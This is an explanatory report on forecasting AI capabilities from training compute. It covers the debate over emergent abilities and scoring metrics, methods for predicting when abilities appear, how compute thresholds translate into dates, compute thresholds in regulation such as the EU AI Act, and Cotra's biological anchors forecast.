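The last row illustrates how hard it was to foresee these abilities. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on that test, Word in Context. GPT-3's developers suspected that the network's design or training method was the cause, and suggested trying a different design at a similar size. Google later trained PaLM without that change but with about eight times as much compute, and PaLM beat chance.

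The figures in the last column are much too rough to be read as compute requirements, because developers train only a few models of each design. The second-largest PaLM model used 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP and the largest used nearly nine times as much, so PaLM's threshold on Word in Context could be anywhere between the two.

The thresholds also differ between model designs. On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 rose above chance at 2 × 10²² FLOP, while Google's LaMDA needed 10²³, five times as much. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance and the largest GPT-3 did not, though the two models had used almost the same amount of compute. Wei and colleagues suggest better data and differences in design as possible reasons, and say that the scale at which an ability appears isn't a fixed property of the ability.

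Once researchers know an ability is possible, they often find a way to produce it in smaller models. At first, training models on tasks phrased as instructions helped only those with at least 68 billion parameters, but another group soon got the same behaviour from a model with 11 billion. The falling compute requirement described in earlier sections can therefore also be seen in individual abilities.

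### Does the jump come from the scoring?

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", whereas linear or continuous metrics show smooth, predictable change. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), most of the curves became smooth when the three researchers plotted the same results with continuous metrics, though they accepted that some real discontinuities might exist.

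The earlier example of a task whose ten steps must all go right shows how this can happen. If a model's errors are independent, its chance of completing the task is its accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per step | Tasks finished |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 85% | 20% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

On a test with 100 such tasks, the models in the first two rows would probably finish one or none. A researcher who saw only finished tasks would conclude that going from 50% to 60% had made no difference. A researcher who had scored each step instead could have extended the trend to predict the later success.

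Where this explanation is right, jumps should be easier to forecast. The explanation also helps explain why OpenAI's forecasts for HumanEval worked. In this example, the logarithm of the finishing rate is ten times the logarithm of the accuracy per step, so taking logarithms removes most of the apparent jump.

But forecasting this way requires knowing what the steps are and being able to score them. This is easy for long addition, but there is no agreed list of steps for finding a new flaw in a piece of software. Small errors in the forecast of accuracy per step also lead to larger errors on longer tasks. If accuracy per step could be either 97% or 99%, the success rate would be 74% or 90% on a ten-step task, and 5% or 37% on a hundred-step task.

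Even if the scoring argument is right, the jump in finished tasks is real, because someone who needs a working program can't use one that is nine-tenths right. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail score but rises smoothly on a finer one. The answer depends partly on how "emergent" is defined. For forecasting, it matters more whether anyone was using the finer score before the jump.

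Wei and colleagues had already found, on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, that the probability that models gave to the right answer was improving while the usual scores were still near zero. But they couldn't use this to predict where the scores would start to rise. They also pointed out that abilities emerge even on multiple-choice tests, where a model doesn't have to get a long answer exactly right.

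### Jumps that remain under a smoother score

Multiple-choice questions became important to the dispute. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested the scoring argument on MMLU and a similar test called C-Eval, using copies of models saved at intervals during training. Besides accuracy, they measured the probability the model gave to the correct answer and the model's Brier score. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the probability the model gives each option and the ideal probability, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. A model that gives 25% to each of four options scores 0.75, and a perfect model scores 0.

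Both of these measures are continuous, so the jump should have disappeared if pass-or-fail scoring had caused it. Instead, all three measures stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain level, then began to improve. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) also found that a jump remained on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, when they used a continuous score.

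*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) argues that multiple-choice scores are so hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 30%. It chooses correctly if the three wrong answers get 25%, 25% and 20%, but not if they get 40%, 20% and 10%. Even a forecaster who predicted the 30% perfectly would need to predict how the other 70% is divided to know the score.

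The scoring argument therefore seems right about many of the original examples, but not all. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) report in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that Schaeffer and colleagues themselves found that about 8% of the BIG-Bench tests with the sharpest jumps still showed them under better measures.

Du and colleagues' result also suggests splitting a forecast into two steps. The first is to predict loss from compute, and OpenAI showed with GPT-4 that this can work very well if the training method stays the same. The second is to predict an ability from loss, which is harder because someone has to find the level of loss at which the ability appears.

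### Predicting one ability from others

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, thought that some jumps might look sudden because researchers had tested too few models. With only five models spread over several orders of magnitude of compute, a smooth but steep curve looks like a step. They therefore used models that other people had already trained, 77 of them from 21 families. (A family is a set of models of different sizes with the same training recipe, such as Llama 2.)

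Some model families gain much more ability from the same compute than others, so Ruan and colleagues built a common scale from models' scores on eight well-known tests rather than from compute. The scores were so closely related that three composite scores accounted for about 97% of the variation between models, and the first alone accounted for nearly 80%. Within a family, this first composite rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute.

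They then fitted an S-shaped curve from the composite scores to the task they wanted to predict. They used 47 weaker models for the fitting, none trained with more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 (8.4 × 10²² FLOP), and kept 30 stronger ones for testing. The tasks included four that Wei and colleagues had described as emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. By 2024, so many of the weaker models were nearly perfect at arithmetic that Ruan and colleagues had to lower the compute limit to a quarter of its original value to make the test interesting. The curves predicted the stronger models' performance well, while predictions from training compute were much worse.

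Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and promised to check them on future models. By September they had tested 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the predictions held on the four emergent tasks. That is better evidence than most work in this field provides, because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to fit the new models.

However, predicting how well a new model will unscramble words requires that model's scores on the other tests, so the model must already be trained. To make the prediction before training, a forecaster has to predict the composite scores too. The forecaster can do this using the straight line from compute to the composite scores, but only if the developer keeps using the same recipe.

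Ruan and colleagues showed that abilities rise together. They also predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks over many steps, from its scores on simpler tests and the record of weaker models. Programming ability mattered most. So an ability that seems to appear suddenly may follow quite closely from others that people were already measuring.

### Making the jump come early

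Curves like those of Ruan and colleagues work best when some of the weaker models already do slightly better than chance. Snell and colleagues studied the harder case, in which every existing model still performs at chance. They fine-tuned the weak models on the task and found that fine-tuned models start to succeed at a higher loss, and therefore with less pre-training compute, than models that are only given a few examples in the prompt. Using more fine-tuning data reduced the compute needed further.

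They described the jump with a simple bent line:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the model's pre-training loss, B is the score from guessing, and E is the loss at which the ability appears. While the loss is above E, the score stays at B. Once the loss falls below E, the score rises in a straight line with slope A. They repeated the fine-tuning with different amounts of data, D, and fitted a second formula for how the bend moves:

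E = k × (log D)^α + C

To predict what happens without fine-tuning, they reduced D to the handful of examples that an ordinary prompt contains.

Snell and colleagues tested this on OpenLLaMA, a series of open models. They fitted the formulas using only versions of the 3-billion-parameter model, whose performance on the tasks was trivial. They then used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models to find where each ability actually appeared. On all four tests, the prediction was within 0.1 of the true loss. They also removed the best of the small models one at a time to see how early the forecast would still have worked.

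| Test | What it measures | Lead in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge of many subjects | 4.3-fold |
| GSM8K | School maths problems in words | 3.9-fold |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3-fold |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9-fold |

A fourfold lead is roughly one year's growth in pre-training compute, which Epoch AI estimated at four- to fivefold a year for 2025. The lead is imprecise, though. Under Kaplan and colleagues' formula, lowering the loss from 2.0 to 1.9 takes 2.8 times as much compute. OpenLLaMA won't follow that formula exactly, but an error of 0.1 in the loss could amount to much of the lead. On GSM8K, one forecast also failed even though an earlier one, made from weaker models, had succeeded.

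On APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, the largest Llama 2 model solved only 0.16% at its first attempt. Snell and colleagues also predicted that the ability to solve these problems would most likely appear in a Llama 2 model with about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Nobody has been able to check this forecast because Meta never released a Llama 2 model with more than 70 billion parameters.

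Even a successful forecast of this kind applies to only one training recipe. Snell and colleagues compared two versions of OpenLLaMA that differed only in their training text. When they measured both models' loss on the same text, the second version began to beat chance on MMLU at a higher loss than the first. They also don't know why fine-tuning brings the jump forward. It might speed up a change inside the model or draw out an ability that is already there. The second possibility raises the same question of latent ability that came up with o1.

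### How often does a simple curve work?

The studies so far looked at a few tasks each, and researchers may have picked tasks on which forecasting works. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. They counted how many tasks have scores that fall close to a straight line when plotted against a suitably transformed loss. Forecasters want a straight line because they can extend it.

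Scores improved predictably on 18 of 46 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or were too noisy to be useful.

The 39% doesn't measure the share of all abilities that one can predict, because some of the failures depend on the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, scores went up and down in one group's models and followed a clean curve in another's, partly because the groups offered different numbers of answers to choose from. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods may overcome these problems. But a forecaster who has only one set of small models can't tell whether a failure comes from the experiment.

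They also found that the text used to measure the loss can change the forecast. Some models were trained on a collection of web text called C4 and others on one called RedPajama. On a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner when the loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models seemed to improve sooner when it was measured on computer code. This is a reason for caution about OpenAI's published loss figures, which were all measured on code.

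*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) is more optimistic. It reports that accuracy follows a simple law in training compute, so forecasters can predict accuracy directly from compute, without using the loss. The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Zhang and colleagues, reviewing this research, describe such laws as reliable under controlled conditions. A single company that trains a series of models in the same way comes close to those conditions, but outsiders comparing different companies' models do not.

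### The same recipe trained hundreds of times

All of these methods assume that the same recipe and amount of compute always give the same result. Zhao and colleagues tested this by training the same small models repeatedly with different random seeds. The seed determines the starting values of the parameters and the order of the training data, and developers normally choose it arbitrarily.

Researchers trained Transformers to add numbers up to 35 digits long and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes, some models learned a way of adding that worked for longer numbers and others failed almost completely, with few in between. As the models got larger, the proportion that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success.

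This can make a gradual change look like a jump, because developers usually train just one model of each size. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a small model has a 10% chance of gaining an ability, a medium one 50% and a large one 90%. A developer who trains one of each will first see the ability in the small model 10% of the time, in the medium one 45% and in the large one about 40%. The other 5% of the time, none of them will have it. Two developers using the same recipe could therefore report thresholds that differ by orders of magnitude without either having made a mistake.

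The models also needed a minimum size to gain the ability. Successful models appeared suddenly once the network had three layers, and one-layer models failed however wide Zhao and colleagues made them. Reaching the minimum size didn't guarantee the ability, and the size at which most runs succeeded was larger. Wei and colleagues' thresholds could be overestimates, both for this reason and because of the gaps between models.

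Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token of the answer, and the models still fell into two groups, so the split didn't come from pass-or-fail scoring.

To see whether this happens in real language models, they took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, and continued training it on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each proportion of MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions, most models scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the multiple-choice format. With 10%, some stayed near zero and others scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all 80 scored about 25% or higher. The larger 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the format every time with only 10%.

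This test is much more limited than repeating a whole training run, and it mostly measures the ability to answer in the right format. Nobody has trained a frontier model 80 times, and nobody is likely to, given what one run costs. Large runs may be much more consistent, since more data or a larger model usually made success more reliable in these experiments. But forecasters are most interested in the abilities that the best models have only just acquired, and Zhao and colleagues would expect the seed to matter most for those.

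### How far ahead forecasts work

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, avoided choosing a curve by training a small neural network on the records of 144 training runs, each with scores on 66 tasks. Given the first 20% of a new run, the network predicts the scores for the rest of it. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curves, even though those curves used the true future loss. It also worked on models up to 12 times as large as any in its training data.

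Low average errors can be misleading, because many scores hardly change. On MMLU, always guessing the average score from the training data gave an error of 3.9 points. The S-shaped curve's error was only slightly lower, at 3.6, while the network's was 2.0. The network also picked the better of two training runs 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, which is useful to a developer deciding which run to stop. But all 66 tasks are classification tasks, in which a model chooses among given answers, and an average over them doesn't measure how well the network predicts the occasional sudden jump.

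The range of a forecast depends on how much of the ability is already visible.

| Forecast | What the forecaster needs | Longest lead in compute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's loss (OpenAI) | Small runs with the same recipe | About 10,000-fold |
| GPT-4's programming score, without the hardest problems (OpenAI) | Small models that sometimes solve each problem | About 1,000-fold |
| Scores later in a training run (Hu and colleagues) | The first fifth of the run | 5-fold |
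| The point at which models start to beat chance (Snell and colleagues) | Weak models fine-tuned on the task | 2- to 4-fold |

Ruan and colleagues' method isn't in the table because it doesn't start from compute. A developer who keeps the same training recipe can predict loss very far ahead, and can predict performance nearly as far ahead on tasks that its small models sometimes get right. If every existing model performs at chance, the furthest demonstrated prediction is for a model trained with about four times as much compute, and that figure comes from small models and standard tests. When the recipe changes too, as it did with o1, curves fitted to the old recipe are of little use.

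All of these methods also need a test for the ability, so somebody must have thought of that ability in advance. In 2026 OpenAI could name the range of loss in which it expected new abilities, but not the abilities themselves, and no method described here could have identified them. A forecaster in that position can project compute, and even loss, without knowing which abilities will appear.

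## What does a necessary condition allow a forecaster to say about dates?

If a jump requires a certain amount of compute, a forecaster can rule out every date before that compute is available. But the forecaster can't tell how soon afterwards the jump will come, even knowing exactly which ability to look for and how much compute it takes.

### Why the arrival of the compute is hardly news

Let J be the event that a particular jump happens within the next five years. Let N be the event that, within the same five years, some developer trains a model with the compute that the jump requires. If J can't happen without N, then

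P(J) = P(N) × P(J given N)

P(J given N) is the probability of the jump if the compute arrives. The formula would normally have another term for the chance that the jump happens without the compute, but that term is zero if the compute is necessary.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the compute has a 90% chance of arriving in time and that the jump has a 30% chance of happening if it does. The forecast for the jump is then 0.9 × 0.3, or 27%. The forecast rises only 3 points, to 30%, if the compute arrives, but falls to zero if it becomes certain that the compute won't arrive in time.

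News that the compute has arrived adds so little because the forecaster already expected it. The news multiplies the forecast by 1/P(N), where P(N) is the chance the forecaster had given to the compute arriving, so the multiplier is close to 1 when P(N) is high. The table keeps P(J given N) at 30% and changes only P(N).

| Chance that the compute arrives | Forecast for the jump now | Forecast once the compute arrives | Average change in the forecast |
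|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 30% | 15 points |
| 90% | 27% | 30% | 5.4 points |
| 99% | 29.7% | 30% | 0.6 points |

The last column weights each possible change by its probability. In the middle row, a 90% chance of gaining 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 27 give an average change of 5.4 points. Forecasters use measures of this kind to decide which questions are worth asking. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked AI experts which future events would change their minds about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They ranked the events by "value of information", which depends on the expected change in a forecast. An event that would transform the forecast but almost certainly won't happen gets a low score. By the same reasoning, so does an event that almost certainly will happen.

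According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of frontier language models has grown steadily since 2020, by about 5-fold a year (90% confidence interval: 4- to 6-fold), or roughly 10,000-fold in all. The steadier this growth is, the less a forecaster learns from another year of it about when the next jump in capability will come. For example, compute kept growing during the eighteen months between GPT-4 and o1, but a forecaster could not tell from that growth when reasoning models would arrive.

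A steady trend in compute is much more useful for predicting dates if the compute is nearly sufficient as well as necessary, so that P(J given N) is close to 1. With a fixed training recipe, for example, a forecaster who knows when the compute will be available can also predict when the loss will reach a given level. P(J given N) could be far lower for jumps that also depend on somebody finding a new method, and the compute trend doesn't help to estimate it.

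The 30% in the example is an average over all the dates on which the compute might arrive. If it arrives in the first year, developers have four more years to find whatever else they need, so the forecast should rise above 30%. If it arrives in the last month, the forecast should fall below 30%.

The example also treats necessity as certain, which is hard to justify because GPT-5 may have beaten GPT-4.5 with less compute. If the jump has a 5% chance of happening even without the compute, the forecast starts at 27.5% and falls to 5%, instead of zero, when the compute fails to arrive. That is still a large fall, but a forecaster who treats necessity as proven will be too confident that the jump can't happen without the compute.

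### Turning compute into a date

To get a date, a forecaster needs to know how far away the required compute is and how quickly developers are closing the gap. The usual calculation is

years until the jump = (threshold − present level) / (g + a) + delay

The threshold is the compute that the jump requires with today's methods, and the present level is the compute of the largest run so far, both in orders of magnitude. Each year, growth in training compute raises the present level by *g* orders of magnitude and algorithmic progress lowers the compute needed by *a*, so the two rates add. The delay is the time between having enough compute and achieving the jump.

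Suppose that the threshold is three orders of magnitude above the present level and that compute grows 5-fold a year, so g is 0.70. (All the inputs here are illustrative, although the growth rate matches Epoch AI's estimate.) The time to reach the threshold, before adding any delay, is then:

| Algorithmic progress | Years to reach the threshold | Growth in the largest run by then | Fall in the compute required by then |
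|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.29 | 1,000-fold | None |
| 3-fold a year | 2.55 | 61-fold | 16-fold |
| 6-fold a year | 2.03 | 26-fold | 38-fold |

With no algorithmic progress, developers reach the threshold in about 4.3 years. Progress of 3-fold a year shortens this to about two and a half years, and 6-fold a year shortens it by only another six months. Both rates are within the range of published estimates. However, those estimates mostly measure catching up, and the rate for the leaders might be lower.

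The present level of compute is uncertain too. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would put the threshold in this example at 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If another company has secretly completed a run three times as large, the gap to the threshold is about half an order of magnitude smaller, and the middle date comes about five months earlier.

The formula doesn't specify the delay. The delay can't be zero, because developers need time to train a model after they get the chips. Beyond that, it depends on how long they take to find the missing parts. If they have a 30% chance of finding them in each year after reaching the threshold, the jump becomes more likely than not after about two years. If the yearly chance is 10%, that takes between six and seven years. The dates differ by more than four years, even though the compute trend and threshold are the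 same in both cases.

Past delays range from eighteen months for o1 to one month for R1, which followed o1's example, so they don't show which figure to use. The longer delay is the better comparison for a jump that nobody has made before, but it is only one case.

### What an uncertain threshold does to the date

The threshold is usually the least certain number in the calculation. Dividing its error in orders of magnitude by g + a gives the resulting error in the date, in years. At the middle rate in the table, g + a is 1.18, so a standard deviation of one order of magnitude in the threshold adds a standard deviation of about 0.85 years to the date, and one of three orders adds about 2.5 years.

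With a normal distribution, the central two-thirds of the dates run from 1.7 to 3.4 years from now in the first case, and from today to 5.1 years from now in the second. If the best guess is that the threshold is three orders of magnitude away, and the standard deviation is also three, there is about a 16% chance that developers have already passed it. If they have, the jump could come as soon as somebody finds the right method, and watching compute would give no warning.

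Better measurements of the compute trend would hardly narrow this range. The middle estimate is 2.8 years if compute grows 4-fold a year, 2.55 years if it grows 5-fold, and 2.4 years if it grows 6-fold. These growth rates cover Epoch AI's whole 90% interval, but the date moves by less than five months. A forecaster would do better to spend time on the threshold or the delay, though both are much harder to study.

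Disagreement of three orders of magnitude is also realistic. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which set a limit on training compute that nobody may exceed. These limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, even though all four are meant to prevent dangerous training runs. Some of the difference may come from the drafters wanting different margins of safety, rather than from different estimates of where danger begins.

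### An earliest date, for fixed methods

With today's methods, the jump in the example can't happen until the largest run reaches 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If compute keeps growing 5-fold a year, that will take 4.3 years. The jump could come later than that, but it could come sooner only if compute grows faster than expected or methods improve.

But methods do improve, which moves the threshold. The estimate of 2.55 years includes algorithmic progress and assumes that it continues at exactly 3-fold a year. A single good idea could bring that date forward. At 60-fold a year, the higher of MIRI's two estimates, developers would reach the threshold in 1.2 years. The formula therefore gives a guess at the earliest date, and the jump could come before or after it.

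"Methods" has to include how developers run a model as well as how they train it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on regulating inference, suggests as a hypothetical example that a capability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10²⁴ if the model can reason at length or try many answers. Lowering the threshold a hundredfold would bring the earliest date forward by almost three years if compute keeps growing at its current rate.

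The dates a forecaster can give also depend on which reading of necessity they accept. Reading (a), that compute is necessary with the methods of the day, gives a threshold only for those methods. Reading (b), that each new record needs more compute than earlier systems used, gives no threshold, because the next record could need ten times as much compute or 1% more. Reading (c), that every possible method needs some minimum, would give an earliest date that no invention could bring forward, but nobody knows the minimum.

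Even the limited version is useful, because outsiders can sometimes tell that the necessary compute doesn't exist. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, has as much computing capacity as 1.5 million H100 chips. If an H100 is as fast as three A100s and the chips run at a third of their rated speed, the site performs about 4.7 × 10²⁰ operations per second. A run of 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take 34 years there. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. The same run would take 14 years at that capacity.

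Gigawatt-scale data centres also take about two years to build, so a developer can't suddenly acquire the necessary capacity. Developers could combine several sites or use chips more efficiently, but that is unlikely to shorten 34 years to a few months. A forecaster who is confident about the threshold could therefore rule out the jump with today's methods for the next year or two. In the probability formula, P(N) is then zero, so the forecast probability is also zero.

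Algorithmic progress can quickly invalidate such an assurance. If it cuts the compute required 3-fold a year, the requirement falls 16-fold in about two and a half years, to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Hyperion could complete a run of that size in about ten months.

### Forecasting the effect of a slowdown

A necessary condition also supports conditional forecasts, such as "if compute grows more slowly, the jump will come later". These forecasts are useful because compute growth might slow. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as the compute in the largest training runs. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to increase their compute faster than the world's supply of chips because other users still have most of the chips. Once these companies have a much larger share, their growth will depend more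 directly on how many chips the industry makes.

If compute grows 2.5-fold a year in the earlier example, and algorithmic progress stays at 3-fold a year, the date moves from 2.55 years to 3.4. If compute stops growing, it moves to 6.3 years. A forecaster doesn't need to know the delay to estimate these differences, as long as the delay is the same in each case.

However, the calculation assumes that methods go on improving at the same rate when compute slows. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that they wouldn't, because researchers need compute to find better methods. Their model has two equations:

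Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, E is experimental compute and A is the quality of the methods. The product A × C is effective compute. The second equation gives how fast methods improve. More experimental compute speeds up research, while β accounts for ideas becoming harder to find.

If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. Slower growth in compute therefore slows progress in two ways, through smaller training runs and slower research. If training and experimental compute remain fixed shares of the total, and F is a power law, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute. Under these assumptions, if compute growth in the example above fell from 5-fold to 2.5-fold, the date would be about 4.5 years away, a year later than if only training compute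 grew more slowly.

Whitfill and colleagues combined this model with OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute, which imply slower growth from about 2028. On the old trend, AI systems would complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate by 2029, but with the slowdown they would not do so until 2033. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens at the slower rate.

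The history that Whitfill and colleagues used can't confirm the central assumption. Compute and time horizons both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and any two steady trends are proportional to each other, whether or not one causes the other. A better test would include a period when compute growth slowed. They looked for other evidence in two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but share nearly the same methods. In both families, the logarithm of the time horizon rose in a fairly straight line with the logarithm of compute, at a similar slope. The rise levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and Whitfill and colleagues don't regard the result as decisive. They also inferred the time horizons of most of these models from other benchmarks instead of measuring them.

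More recent data don't fit the model easily. The time horizons METR measures began to grow faster in late 2024, while training compute kept growing at about the same rate. Proportional growth can't explain this unless experimental compute also began to grow faster, or the switch to reasoning models changed the relationship between compute and time horizon.

The faster growth also affects the projected delays. If the time horizon kept doubling every 3.8 months from GPT-5.2's 6 hours in December 2025, it would reach a working month of 160 hours in mid-2027, before the slowdown that OpenAI's projections imply. The slowdown would not delay that milestone, though it could still delay later ones. So even a conditional forecast depends on a fairly good estimate of when a milestone would be reached without the slowdown.

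The model's results also depend on its assumption that compute is the only input to research. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the model, and a compute slowdown then has less effect if the number of researchers keeps growing at the old rate. They exclude the case in which AI systems speed up research enough for progress to accelerate without more chips. If that happened, a shortage of compute would no longer rule out early dates in the way the model suggests.

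### Legal thresholds as a filter

The EU's AI Act relies on a similar one-sided inference. A developer whose model exceeds its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP can still argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. Heim and Koessler defend this arrangement because they think models far below the threshold are very unlikely to cause large-scale harm, so regulators can mostly ignore them. Models above it still need testing, so the threshold is useful for ruling out models, just as a compute requirement is useful for ruling out dates.

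Heim and Koessler argue that the filter is hard to evade, because a developer who uses less compute with the same algorithms gets a less capable model. This is reading (a), and it has the same weakness here. They estimate that post-training improvements can help a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20, and suggest that regulators could set the threshold about an order of magnitude lower to allow for future improvements. If the compute required for a dangerous capability falls 3-fold a year, a tenfold margin lasts about 2.1 years, and if it falls 6-fold a year, the margin lasts about 1.3 years.

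Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, thinks the relationship between compute and risk changes too quickly for any fixed threshold. Her main concern is that a dangerous model will fall below the threshold, the one error a filter like this must not make. On a public leaderboard, the best score among models with under 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. She also points out that training thresholds ignore compute used at inference, and two years later *Beyond Training* found that every existing regime still ignored it.

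Some of Hooker's other evidence is weaker. She lists large models that did worse than small ones, but a wasteful large model doesn't show that a small one can be dangerous. She also compares a 2012 system that used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats with one from 2013 that needed two cores and four GPUs. GPUs perform far more operations per second than ordinary cores, so the later system didn't necessarily perform fewer operations. And a small model trained on enormous amounts of text can use more compute than a larger one.

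Hooker recommends replacing the fixed threshold with one that adjusts automatically, for example by selecting the top 5% or 10% of each year's models on an index of several measures. This would give regulators a predictable amount of work. But it would weaken the inference that makes a threshold useful, because a model in the bottom 90% could still be dangerous if most models that year were.

Heim and Koessler agree that thresholds need regular updates, and the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to keep up with technology. But there are good reasons to move it in either direction. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Yet as compute grows, so many models exceed the threshold that it no longer singles out the most advanced. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and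 81 above 10²⁶. A regulator who can't examine 165 models has a reason to raise the threshold, even if some models below the new threshold are dangerous.

Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, which dates from 2023, but that the Commission hadn't committed to doing so. Three years of algorithmic progress at 3-fold a year would reduce the compute needed for a given capability 27-fold. A model as capable as one that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would then need about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, far below the threshold.

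## How do forecasts turn compute trends into dates, and how have they done?

Forecasters have predicted the growth of computing power fairly well, but their dates for advanced AI have still moved by years or decades. Most of the error came from their other estimates, especially of how much compute a capability requires and how fast methods improve.

### A threshold taken from biology

The best-known compute forecast is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a draft report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated when somebody could afford to train it.

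Nobody knew how much compute that would take, so she used biology for reference points, or anchors. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, it has performed about 10²⁴ by the age of 30. At the other extreme, all the nervous systems in evolutionary history may have performed about 10⁴¹, which is 17 orders of magnitude more.

Three of the anchors in between assumed a neural network that does about as much computing as a brain:

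training compute = operations per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

The three anchors differ in how many seconds each training example takes. A model that gets useful feedback every few seconds takes fairly little compute to train. If feedback comes only after weeks of work, each example takes hundreds of thousands of times as much compute. Cotra gave these three anchors a combined weight of 65%. She gave 10% to an anchor based on the size of the human genome, 10% to evolution and 5% to a human lifetime, and left 10% for the possibility that none of the anchors was high enough.

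To turn this distribution into dates, she assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion by 2025, and that spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of US GDP. She also assumed that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research might be transformative enough, and that developers could train it on shorter tasks.

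Cotra's compute forecast has been close so far. Chips delivered roughly 10¹⁷ operations per dollar in 2020. On her price trend, a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ operations in 2025, so a $1 billion training run would perform 4 × 10²⁶ operations. The largest run known to Epoch AI, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶.

Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress was much less accurate. She assumed that the compute required would halve every two and a half years, or fall fourfold in five years. At the 3-fold yearly rate from the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, it would fall 243-fold in that time, though that rate may be too high for the leading developers because it partly measures how fast others catch up. The two estimates differ by nearly two orders of magnitude. In her model, spending, prices and algorithms together gain about 0.39 orders of magnitude a year after 2025, so this one assumption could have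 made her dates more than four years too late.

In 2022 she moved the date by a decade, largely because she had changed the threshold rather than because of the compute trend.

### Does the method give a date or a bound?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, objected to the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and evolution use computation so differently from AI systems that we can learn almost nothing from their totals about how much an AI developer will need. He cited, for example, the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that matching a brain would take about 10¹³ operations per second and expected supercomputers to be that fast by 2010. They reached that speed early in the 2000s, but nobody knew how to make one think like a person.

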